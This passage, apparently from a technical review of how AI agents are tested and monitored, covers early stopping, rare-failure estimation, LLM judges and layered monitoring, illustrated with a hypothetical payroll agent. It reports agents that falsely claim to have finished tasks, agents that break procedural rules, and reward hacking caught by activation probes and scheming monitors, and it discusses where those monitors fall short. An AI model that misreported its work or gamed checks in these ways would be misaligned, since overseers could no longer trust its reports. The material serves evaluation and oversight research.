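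### Stopping runs early, or not running the agent

Dropping tasks leaves the cost of each remaining task unchanged. Shi and colleagues cut that cost with EarlyEval, which ends a run once its result looks clear. In one of their examples, a coding agent worked for 45 steps but made its only change to the program, a correct one, at step 23. Ending the run there would have given the same score for about half the cost.

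EarlyEval uses two small statistical models trained on the traces of other agents that attempted the same benchmark. After each step, one estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and the other the chance that it will fail. Their inputs include repeated actions, error messages and how long ago the agent last edited a file. If either estimate crosses a set threshold, the software ends the run and records the predicted result. Both models run on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond. Using an LLM judge to read the trace at every step would cancel much of the saving from ending runs early.

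On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval ended 35% of the runs early and predicted the outcomes of 95% of those correctly. This saved 26% of the steps and 33% of the text the model had to read, and changed the average agent's score by 1.1 points. The saving in text is larger because an agent typically rereads its growing history at every step, so the last steps involve the most reading. A looser threshold saved 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points. Across all three benchmarks, the recommended settings saved 13% to 26% of the steps.

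EarlyEval predicted failure better than success. On Terminal-Bench, when the scaffold was new to EarlyEval, between a fifth and two fifths of its success predictions were wrong at the thresholds that stopped a useful number of runs early. Shi and colleagues intend EarlyEval for comparing versions during development and recommend complete runs for any final score.

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark without running the agent, using its answers to 100 ordinary questions, most of which cost about a cent each. The researchers took 14 models with known scores on both kinds of test, picked the questions whose results best tracked the agent scores, and fitted a regression. To test the method, they held out each model in turn and predicted its score from the other 13. The predictions missed by 3.8 points on average and put 84% of pairs of models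 in the right order, for less than 1% of the cost of the full agent benchmark.

The selected questions don't have to resemble the agent's work. SWE-bench Verified consists of text-only programming problems, yet 65 of the 100 questions that predict its scores involve images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models most sharply. The prediction therefore relies on a correlation among 14 models, and they warn that the correlation may weaken for a model built or trained differently.

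PACE could help a payroll department shortlist models, but it would be no use for checking new instructions or a new tool. The 100 questions go to the model without its scaffold, so the prediction would be the same before and after the change.

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 16 hours to write and revise the cheap substitute test themselves. This substitute, too, is judged mainly by how well it reproduces the expensive test's rankings and average scores.

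### What averages and rankings leave out

Rare serious failures barely affect either measure. Suppose the payroll agent's test has 519 questions, and a new version of the agent starts overwriting the wrong employee's bank details on one of them. Its score falls by 0.2 points, well within the error of She and Lin's best method. A typical 200-question subset has a 61% chance of omitting that question. If the subset omits it and is fixed, every test will miss the failure until someone runs the full benchmark.

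Ndzomga's filter is worse for this purpose. If nearly every earlier version handled the bank details correctly, the question has a pass rate close to 100% and the filter removes it. Removing it makes sense for ranking agents, but a failure would be most alarming on a question that every version has passed. She and Lin also tried caching, which reuses the old verdict on any question with stable results. Caching would record a pass on the bank-details question without running it.

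EarlyEval has a different gap. It stops runs early, so it can miss harm that an agent would have done later. For example, an agent might correct an employee's pay at step 23, then email that employee the whole department's salaries at step 40. If the run ends at step 23, it counts as a success. Ending a run as a failure can also miss harm, because a stuck agent may try something drastic.

She and Lin acknowledge that they did not measure how often a partial test misses a regression or changes the decision at a release gate. This is the most important missing evidence for using these methods in governance. Until someone collects it, a company can use partial tests to choose between versions during development, keep all its safety test cases in them, and run the full suite before release. Keeping those cases protects against failures that somebody has thought of and that happen nearly every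 time, but it does little about a failure that occurs once in thousands of sessions.

### The price of ruling out a rare failure

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p clean runs. Multiplying that number by HAL's average of $1.84 a run gives the cost of the test. The last column shows how many of the payroll agent's 10,000 monthly sessions could still be bad after it passes.

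| Failure rate ruled out | Clean runs | Cost per version | Bad sessions still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | 100 a month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | 10 a month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | 1 a month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $550,000 | about 1 a year |

These are minimum costs because they assume that no run fails. An agent that fails once in 2,000 sessions has half the failure rate allowed in the second row, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If the company allows one failure, it needs about 4,700 runs, or $8,700. A judge or a person must also examine every run for signs of harm, which adds to the cost.

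None of the methods for shrinking tests reduces these numbers. The bound depends on how many complete runs the tester sees, so halving the number of runs makes it twice as loose. A run that EarlyEval cuts short isn't known to be clean, and PACE doesn't run the agent.

A large company could afford the runs that the last row requires. The study by She and Lin included 574 passes through 519 questions in 52 days, which comes to as many as 298,000 runs, almost exactly the number in that row. The study gives no costs, but at HAL's average price those runs would have cost about $550,000. However, they were spread over a changing series of configurations and always used the same 519 questions. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the company would have to do that many runs on one version of its agent, with tasks as varied as the agent's live use. For most companies, writing the tasks and establishing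 the right answers would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

### Searching for rare failures directly

Repeating the same test is a slow way to study rare events, and statisticians have better methods. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics and chemistry. They argue that language models have so many users that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

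One such method is importance sampling. The tester draws outputs from a model altered to fail more often and counts each failure as P/Q of a failure, where P is the original model's probability of producing that output and Q is the altered model's. Suppose the original fails once in 100,000 runs and the altered model once in ten, with every kind of failure made more likely by the same factor. A thousand runs of the altered model would give about 100 failures, each counting as 1/10,000. Their total, 0.01, divided by 1,000 runs gives the original model's failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate by running the original model repeatedly would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

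*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this idea to language models and explains how it can go wrong. If the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original does, the estimate will usually miss that kind of failure. When such a failure does appear, it gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the altered model fails in different ways from the original.

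Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often rare failures occur without altering the model. They start many outputs, check partway through which ones look most likely to end in the failure being measured, and devote more of the budget to continuing those. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than simply repeating the test. The method uses the model's internal activity to choose which outputs to continue, so a company that rents its model from an outside provider usually couldn't use it.

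Both methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of text. Whether a payroll agent fails also depends on what the database returns. Continuing a half-finished session in several directions would require a copy of the database for each. The tester must also be able to define the failure in advance.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) has the more modest aim of choosing which prompts to run again on a fixed budget. After a few runs of each prompt, it ranks them for further runs using the early results and similarities between prompts. This should suit a company that wants to find and fix failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the tester deliberately reruns the prompts that seem likely to fail.

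### Falling prices and growing tests

The price of a run is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later. If the payroll agent's costs fell at the same rate, the $550,000 test would cost about $42,000 after a year and $3,300 after two.

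The cost of testing agents may fall more slowly than this. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured prices on mathematics, science and games of skill, and prices for agents' work with tools may follow a different path. The decline also slows after a level of performance is first reached, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another.

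A company saves this money only if it switches to a cheaper model, and it must then test the new version. If it moves to the strongest model available, the price may hardly fall. In June 2026, the three leading models that Shi and colleagues list cost between $1.43 and $1.87 per task on SWE-bench Verified, compared with a median of $3.26 in Ndzomga's HAL data. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds and tasks differ, but it suggests that the price came closer to halving than to falling 13-fold.

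Meanwhile, the tests are getting longer. Zhu and colleagues describe research and engineering tasks that each take an agent half a day or a full day, with a single evaluation costing tens of thousands of dollars. Cost can also rise faster than length. If every step adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all of it, doubling the number of steps means about four times as much reading, though providers often discount text the model has already read. A company that moves from quarterly to weekly releases also runs 13 times as many release tests, which cancels a full year of falling prices.

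The number of test runs needed to rule out rare failures grows in proportion to the agent's use, however cheap each run becomes. Suppose the agent handles S live sessions a month and the company will tolerate f bad ones. To show that the failure rate is no higher than f/S, the company needs about 3S/f test runs without a failure. If f = 1, each version needs about three months' worth of sessions, so a company that releases a new version every month would spend about three times as much on testing the agent as on running it. If lower prices lead employees to use the payroll agent ten times as much, the company needs ten times as many test runs to keep the same limit on monthly failures.

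## How far automated judges can be trusted

Test runs are evidence only if their scores are right. Suppose a company wants to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, which takes 3,000 clean runs with perfect scoring. If its LLM judge misses a fifth of failures (a recall of 0.80), the company needs about 3,750 runs to support the same claim. If the judge also has a false positive rate of 3%, it will flag about 110 of those runs even if the agent makes no mistakes.

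### What a judge reads and returns

An LLM judge's prompt contains the scoring criteria, the agent's final reply or whole trace, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score or a verdict such as pass or fail, usually with a written explanation. Some designs also ask it to name the step where the agent went wrong.

A trace can be much longer than a single answer, running to hundreds of steps that depend on one another. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists errors specific to judging traces, such as preferring the longer of two traces when its extra steps add nothing, or overlooking a wrong value that the agent passed to a tool. The payroll agent, for example, might pass the wrong employee's number.

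Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a judge misses if it reads only the request and the reply. The test used 400 traces from a simulated customer-support desk. A hundred were correct, and each of the others contained one planted fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged. A small judge that read only the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often because the text it read was identical. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on correct versions from its flag rate on faulty ones. An even smaller judge had a recall of 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 traces.

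The first judge did much better when it was shown every step and told to check each one. It caught all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs. However, it caught only 18% of invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription when the trace showed no cancellation. When a language model ran the support desk and made mistakes that nobody had planted, the judge caught only 6 of the 13 runs that went wrong. These rates come from one small model. Stronger judges may do better, but no judge can detect a fault that leaves no sign in what it reads.

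### Checking the records instead

Code can sometimes replace the judge by checking the final state of the system, as τ-bench does with its database. This works only if the tester knows the right outcome and code can read the relevant records. In live payroll sessions the tester doesn't know the right outcome, but code can still check whether a correction the agent reported is in the database. Clarity and tone leave no such record, so an automated judge or a person has to assess them.

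Judges are a poor substitute for this check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report finishing a task when the records show otherwise. In τ²-bench, this happened in 45% of failed runs on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the system.

Advani asked five judge models to tell these false successes from real ones, using several prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. They were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better. A simple word-frequency classifier trained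 on labelled runs scored higher than these judges, at 0.83. A company could use its offline state checks to help label runs for training a similar detector.

State checks also miss rule violations, which appear to be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, report that 27% to 78% of the τ-bench runs scored as successes, depending on the model and task type, contained violations such as misstating the policy to the customer. They used GPT-5 as the judge, so these figures include its errors. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with perfect scores on τ²-bench.

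Coded rules can catch some of these violations. In Mohammadi's test, eight rules caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms, but they caught none of the other two types. A payroll department could therefore use a state check for the final figure, coded rules for mandatory steps, and a judge for the rest.

### How well judges rank agent conversations

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, tested 25 models as judges of customer-service agents. Their method avoids the expense of having people label every conversation:

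1. Choose a task and one criterion: friendliness, clarity of communication or task resolution.
2. Run the agent twice, with instructions to perform at two different levels out of bad, acceptable and good.
3. Keep the pair only if two filter models both prefer the run that was meant to be better.
4. Have the judge under test score each run separately, from 0 to 1. The judge is right if the better run gets the higher score, and a tie counts as an error.

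This produced 1,000 pairs for about $24. The judges' mean accuracy was 70.1%, and the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 85.1%. The last column below shows accuracy without the ties.

| Judge | Accuracy | Ties | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.6% | 6.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5% | 23.4% | 91% |
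| Qwen3 4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 85% |

Most of the gap between the best and worst judges comes from ties. Qwen3 4B often gave both runs the same score, but when it scored them differently it was usually right. Those pairs were probably easier, so the last column doesn't show that it is as good a judge as Claude Opus 5. But the column suggests that a company should check whether its judge uses enough of the scoring scale before paying for a larger model.

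The judges were least accurate on clarity, averaging 62.0%, against 67.9% for task resolution and 79.5% for friendliness. Even Claude Opus 5 scored only 73% on clarity. The judges were also worse at telling good runs from acceptable ones (63%) than good from bad (74%). A payroll department would mostly care whether the agent resolved the problem and explained it clearly, and the judges were less accurate on both than on friendliness.

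High scores on this scale are hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues compared a sample of their labels with the majority view of three people, which matched the labels in 85% of the pairs that passed the filters. A judge that always agreed with the majority would therefore score about 85%, roughly the same as Claude Opus 5. The filters may also favour language models as judges, because they kept only pairs that two models ranked as intended.

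How generously the judge scores also matters for a release gate. On the same conversations, Claude Opus 5 gave an average score of 0.32 and Qwen3 4B gave 0.80. Kang and Wang's gate requires at least 0.70 for helpfulness, so changing the judge could change whether the same agent passes. The lenient judges in this study were usually less accurate.

### Judging agents that use a computer

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares automated judges' assessments of agents that operate desktop software with people's assessments. The benchmark has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. People labelled each step of the agents' traces with the subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The judges had to assign the same labels.

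The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. F1 combines the share of true cases the judge finds with the share of its claims that are correct. Both judges used their longest reasoning setting.

| What the judge decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step serves | 97.0 | 97.7 | 98.4 |
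| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 58.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 52.8 | 94.1 |
| Whether the subgoal is complete | 94.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| Approximate cost per trace | $0.82 | $0.05 | – |

Both judges could tell whether a subgoal had been completed nearly as well as people could, but they were much worse at recognising an impossible one. People marked subgoals as infeasible 15.3% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 5.1% of the time. Reasoning widened this gap, since the model's rate was 9.7% with reasoning switched off. A similar judge might reliably confirm that the payroll agent had corrected a record, but fail to notice that the agent should have stopped because the pay period was closed.

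The right judge depends on the question it has to answer. On completion, Luna is almost as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 10,000 traces a month it would cost about $500 instead of $8,200. Payroll traces without screenshots should cost less. Wang and colleagues put each whole trace, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, into a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large, so the results cover one provider's judges.

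Automated judges do fairly well on the simple question of whether a phone agent succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 traces from six benchmarks. The judge that did best on five benchmarks correctly judged 86% to 95% of the traces in the sixth, depending on which benchmark was held out. Judges sometimes missed successes because they relied too much on the last screenshot, or because the change didn't appear on screen, such as a deletion from a database. Checking the system's state directly could catch the second kind of error.

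### Judges from the agent's own model family

A judge may favour agents built on models from its own family. This bias is hard to measure because models from a strong family may earn more support simply by giving better answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same model's answers. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of older open models. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the others, and controlling for human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, so familiarity may explain part of the effect.

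Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. A judge that scores one trace at a time avoids this problem, but it can still favour traces from models in its own family.

Evidence on whether newer judges favour their own answers or model family is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored conversations in which agents handled complaints, and each favoured its own family most. GPT-5 showed the weakest preference. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found that five of six judges preferred their own answers. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency among leading models to favour their own family.

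The size of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task. If a payroll department moves its agent to another model family and keeps the same judge, part of any change in score may come from the judge's bias. It would help reveal this if a judge from a third family and a few people rescored a sample.

### Asking the same judge several times

Another common way to make judges more reliable is to ask more than once. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, applied this to hallucinations, which are claims that are false or that the source documents don't support. Both worked at Galileo, whose products use the method. It has three steps:

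1. Ask a model whether an answer contains a hallucination, and have it reason step by step before saying yes or no.
2. Repeat the question, typically for a total of five calls.
3. Divide the number of yeses by the number of calls, so four yeses out of five give a score of 0.8.

ChainPoll reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a benchmark that Friel and Sanyal assembled, compared with 0.67 for the next best method.

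Taking the majority verdict from repeated calls to a judge reduces random errors. If each call has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of five is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the judge misjudges the same 20% of traces every time, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. A real judge is likely to make both kinds of error. Suppose it always misjudges 10% of traces and has an independent 10% chance, on each call, of misjudging any other trace. Its error rate is 19% with one call and about 11% with five, and more calls can't bring it below 10%.

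Recent tests suggest that repeated calls to the same judge share many of their errors. Mohammadi took the majority verdict of three calls to the step-checking judge, which tripled the time per trace without a measurable gain. The majority missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three calls had raised a flag. In Chang and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5's scores for the same conversation typically varied by only about 0.02 between runs, which leaves little random error for pooling to remove.

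SiliconANGLE describes ChainPoll as a way of reducing the cost of evaluation. The original paper, by Friel and Sanyal, supports this only in comparison with methods that need 20 or more calls per answer, and it also lists two methods that need at most one. Five calls to a model cost about five times as much as one call of the same length, although they can run in parallel to limit the delay. Friel and Sanyal note that several calls to GPT-3.5 cost less at the time than one to GPT-4, but that saving comes from using a cheaper model. Galileo later pursued the same kind of saving with Luna, its small evaluator model.

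### Asking several different judges

Using judges from different companies might seem to solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

- k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

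where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even on the questions in the first set where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of these questions are ambiguous, and the correlation between judges may be different for agent traces. But Kohli found a similar result when judges had to choose the better of two answers. These results weaken the case for making an agent wait until several validators agree, because three approvals may provide far less assurance than three independent checks.

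### Correcting a biased judge with human labels

A company can estimate the true failure rate from a judge's flags if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses recall and specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The judge's flags consist of the bad sessions it catches and the acceptable ones it wrongly flags:

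- flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

- true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of the payroll agent's sessions, and a sample labelled by people shows that it has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate of bad sessions is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 sessions, about 260 are bad. The judge catches 208 of these and misses 52, and it wrongly flags 292 others.

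The size of the labelled sample limits how precise the correction can be. If people had labelled 200 acceptable sessions and 50 bad ones, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be between zero and nearly 6%. Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, because almost all sessions are acceptable and a small error in the estimated false positive rate affects thousands of them. With 2,000 labelled acceptable sessions, the margin would fall to about 1.2 points.

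For rare failures, human labels alone may give a better estimate than a corrected judge. In this example, labelling 250 random sessions would give a margin of about 2 points, compared with 3 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge does better when it is accurate and the rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. The judge is still useful for finding individual bad sessions, which a small random sample would mostly miss.

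### When the judge's error rates change

The formula assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the labelled sample and the sessions under review. Suppose a new version of the payroll agent fails twice as often, in 5.2% of sessions, but ends its failed sessions with more confident messages. If this halves the judge's recall to 0.40, the judge will flag 4.9% of sessions. With the old recall, the formula will give an estimated failure rate of 2.5%, so the company will not see the increase.

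The company could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw an agent that hasn't become worse. If the failure rate stays at 2.6% but specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.95, the formula gives an estimate of 5.1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting for a judge's error rates made a comparison between two models less accurate. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence range that excluded any advantage for it. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones; its recall plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this number, so a low value greatly magnifies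 any mismatch between the shared error rates and the judge's actual error rates for each model.

Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the range became too wide to be useful. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which takes the failure rate in a labelled sample from the model under test and adjusts it according to how the judge's flag rate differs between that sample and the remaining cases. It gives the judge's flags less weight when the judge is weak. In the biology test it correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated the lead. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods become biased if the failure rate differs between the labelled sample and the sessions under review, so a payroll department should draw the sample at random from those sessions.

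A judge's error rates can also change when both the agent and the judge's model stay the same. Mohammadi reran one judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of its serving software, and the number of correct runs it flagged fell from 33 to 23 out of 100. A company therefore needs new human labels whenever the agent, the judge or the judge's serving software changes, and periodic samples in case something else has changed.

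## Monitoring training runs and live use

A company that knows its judge's error rates still has to decide how many live sessions to score with it. The company chooses how many test cases to run before release, but the number of live sessions depends on how much employees use the agent, and the cost of scoring them rises with use. Three common ways to keep online evaluation affordable are to score a sample of sessions, to score all of them with a small specialised model, or to run a cheap check on all of them and use the expensive judge only on those the check flags.

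### What online evaluation costs

The monthly cost of a judge is roughly

- cost = N × s × T × p

where N is the number of sessions, s the share that the judge scores, T the number of tokens it reads per session, and p the price per token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose a payroll session fills 50,000 tokens and the judge costs $2 per million tokens. Each session then costs $0.10 to score. Scoring all 10,000 sessions in a month costs $1,000, and scoring a 5% sample costs $50. The judge's written verdict adds a little more.

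Wang and colleagues' prices of $0.82 per trace for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.05 for GPT-5.6 Luna already combine T and p. At those prices, 10,000 sessions a month would cost:

| Approach | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Sol scores a 5% sample | $410 |
| Luna scores everything | $500 |
| Luna scores everything, and Sol rescores the 5% that Luna flags | $910 |
| Sol scores everything | $8,200 |

At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, running the agent would cost $18,400, more than twice as much as the most expensive row. So a company of this size could probably afford to have a strong judge score every finished session once. Cost becomes a bigger obstacle when several judges must read every step, or when there are millions of sessions.

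### What a random sample misses

If a company scores a random share s of its sessions and n sessions go badly, the chance that the sample includes none of the bad ones is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of incidents must satisfy

- (1 − s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

For a 5% sample the result is 58.4, so 59 incidents must occur.

| Share scored | Chance of missing all of ten incidents | Incidents needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
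|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

If the payroll agent corrupts ten records a month, 59 incidents take about six months to accumulate. This assumes that the judge detects every bad session in the sample. If its recall is 0.80, a 5% sample is effectively a 4% sample, so the number rises to 74 incidents and the wait to more than seven months.

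Finding one incident also doesn't correct the others. A 5% sample contains, on average, 0.5 of the ten corrupted records. If all ten have the same cause, such as a new date format in the database, one example may be enough for the company to search for the rest, but if the causes are unrelated, the records outside the sample stay in the payroll uncorrected.

Random samples are much better for detecting drift in ordinary quality than for finding rare harm. If 10% of sessions contain an unclear reply, a random sample of 500 sessions will include about 50 of them. The estimated rate will have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a rise to 15%.

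### Sampling where the risk is

Several vendors, including Maxim AI, focus their sampling on risky sessions. SiliconANGLE reports that Confident AI combines sampling with targeted metrics and adds results from live use to its test datasets.

Suppose 1,000 of the payroll agent's 10,000 sessions involve a change to pay or bank details. The company can still score only 500 sessions, but it now takes 400 from this risky group and 100 from the other 9,000. How well this works depends on how many of the ten incidents are in the risky group.

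| Incidents in the risky group | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 2 of 10 | 67% |
| 1 of 10 | 46% |
| None | 11% |

A random sample of 500 would have a 40% chance of including at least one incident. Risk-based sampling does better if even one incident falls in the risky group, but much worse if the company has misjudged the risk entirely. For example, the agent might protect bank details but reveal colleagues' salaries when employees ask about holiday cover, and the company would score only about one in 90 of those conversations.

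Unequal sampling also complicates estimates of the overall failure rate. To correct for this, the company weights each bad session by one divided by its chance of selection, so a bad session from the risky group counts as 2.5 and one from outside it counts as 90. A single bad session from outside the risky group can therefore raise the estimate from a handful of bad sessions a month to about a hundred.

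No list of risks is likely to be complete. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), published by OpenAI, argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use. Its approach uses reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of failure. An employee who writes "that isn't my account" identifies a problem that nobody had to define beforehand. This method won't help if the employee doesn't notice the error, or notices an overpayment and keeps quiet. The company should therefore keep some random sampling outside the risky group, even though it will rarely find anything.

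### Scoring every session with a small model

Scoring everything removes the need to guess where the risk is. Small models, such as Galileo's Luna (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna), make this cheaper because they use less computation per token.

Galileo's co-founder and its marketing chief told SiliconANGLE that Luna detects hallucinations, including in systems that answer from retrieved documents, at a tiny fraction of the cost and delay of a general-purpose judge. They said customers can score every live session without moving the checks outside the agent's workflow. Customers can also fine-tune Luna, or train it further on their own feedback, to catch overconfidence, flattery and broken rules.

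These are the company's own claims, and the article includes no outside measurements. Even strong results on hallucinations would not show whether Luna suits a payroll agent, which can quote the leave policy correctly while changing the wrong employee's record. A buyer should have people label a few hundred of its own traces and compare Luna's recall and false positive rate on them with those of a larger judge.

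Independent research offers some support for small trained monitors in general. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports training an open model with 27 billion parameters to detect scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its users would reject. The monitor is "black-box" because it doesn't see the agent's internal activity. It did better than smaller commercial models that had only been given instructions, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that is a 2025 model, so the result is weak evidence of how a small monitor compares with the best judges available now.

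A small model that reads every session can find more incidents than a more accurate judge that reads only a sample. A perfect judge that reads 5% of sessions finds 5% of the incidents on average. A small model with a recall of 0.60 that reads everything finds 60%, or six of the payroll agent's ten. But with a false positive rate of 3%, the small model would wrongly flag about 300 sessions a month, whereas a judge with the same rate would wrongly flag about 15 in the sample.

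The small model may also miss the same kind of incident every time. If it never flags payments to the wrong account, using it to score every session won't find them. A stronger judge or a person would have to read some of the sessions it passed.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Layered monitoring combines the coverage of a cheap check with the accuracy of an expensive one. Its cost is

- cost = N × (c₁ + f × c₂)

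where c₁ is the price of the cheap check per session, c₂ the price of the expensive one, and f the share of sessions that the cheap check flags.

Suppose the first layer has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of the payroll agent's 10,000 sessions, it flags nine of the ten bad ones and about 500 acceptable ones. The second layer reads only those 509 sessions. If it recognises 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable ones, the company gets about 58 alarms, of which eight are real incidents. At the prices for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, this monitoring costs about $920 a month.

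Since the second layer removes most false alarms, the company can make the first layer very sensitive. But the second layer checks only what the first one flags, so the system's recall can't exceed the first layer's.

One safeguard is to also send the second layer a random share of the sessions that the first layer didn't flag. In the example, sending 2% would add about 190 sessions and $156 a month. Even if the second layer found nothing wrong in them, by the rule of three, about 150 of the 9,500 unflagged sessions could still be bad. The random share would reveal whether the first layer often misses a common problem, but it would probably not reveal the one missed incident.

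The first layer can be an activation probe, a small classifier that can cost less to run than any language model. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe uses those numbers to estimate whether something is present, such as an attempt to cheat. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model, while a probe adds almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations. The research it summarises concerned misuse by users and found that combining probes with a language-model classifier reduced both cost and errors.

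Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a simple way to find a useful signal in the activations:

1. Collect simple code examples with and without cheating.
2. Average the model's activations over each group.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v.
4. Score new activations, a, by the product v · a, which is higher the further they point in that direction.

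If the activations consist of 5,000 numbers, step 4 takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token. A monitor with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 54 billion, about five million times as many.

To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information. These results suggest that the direction does relate to cheating, but also that a probe based on it could raise false alarms, because neither passage is itself an attempt to cheat. For example, a payroll agent explaining the company's rules on overtime fraud might trigger the probe, and a judge reading the session could then dismiss the alarm.

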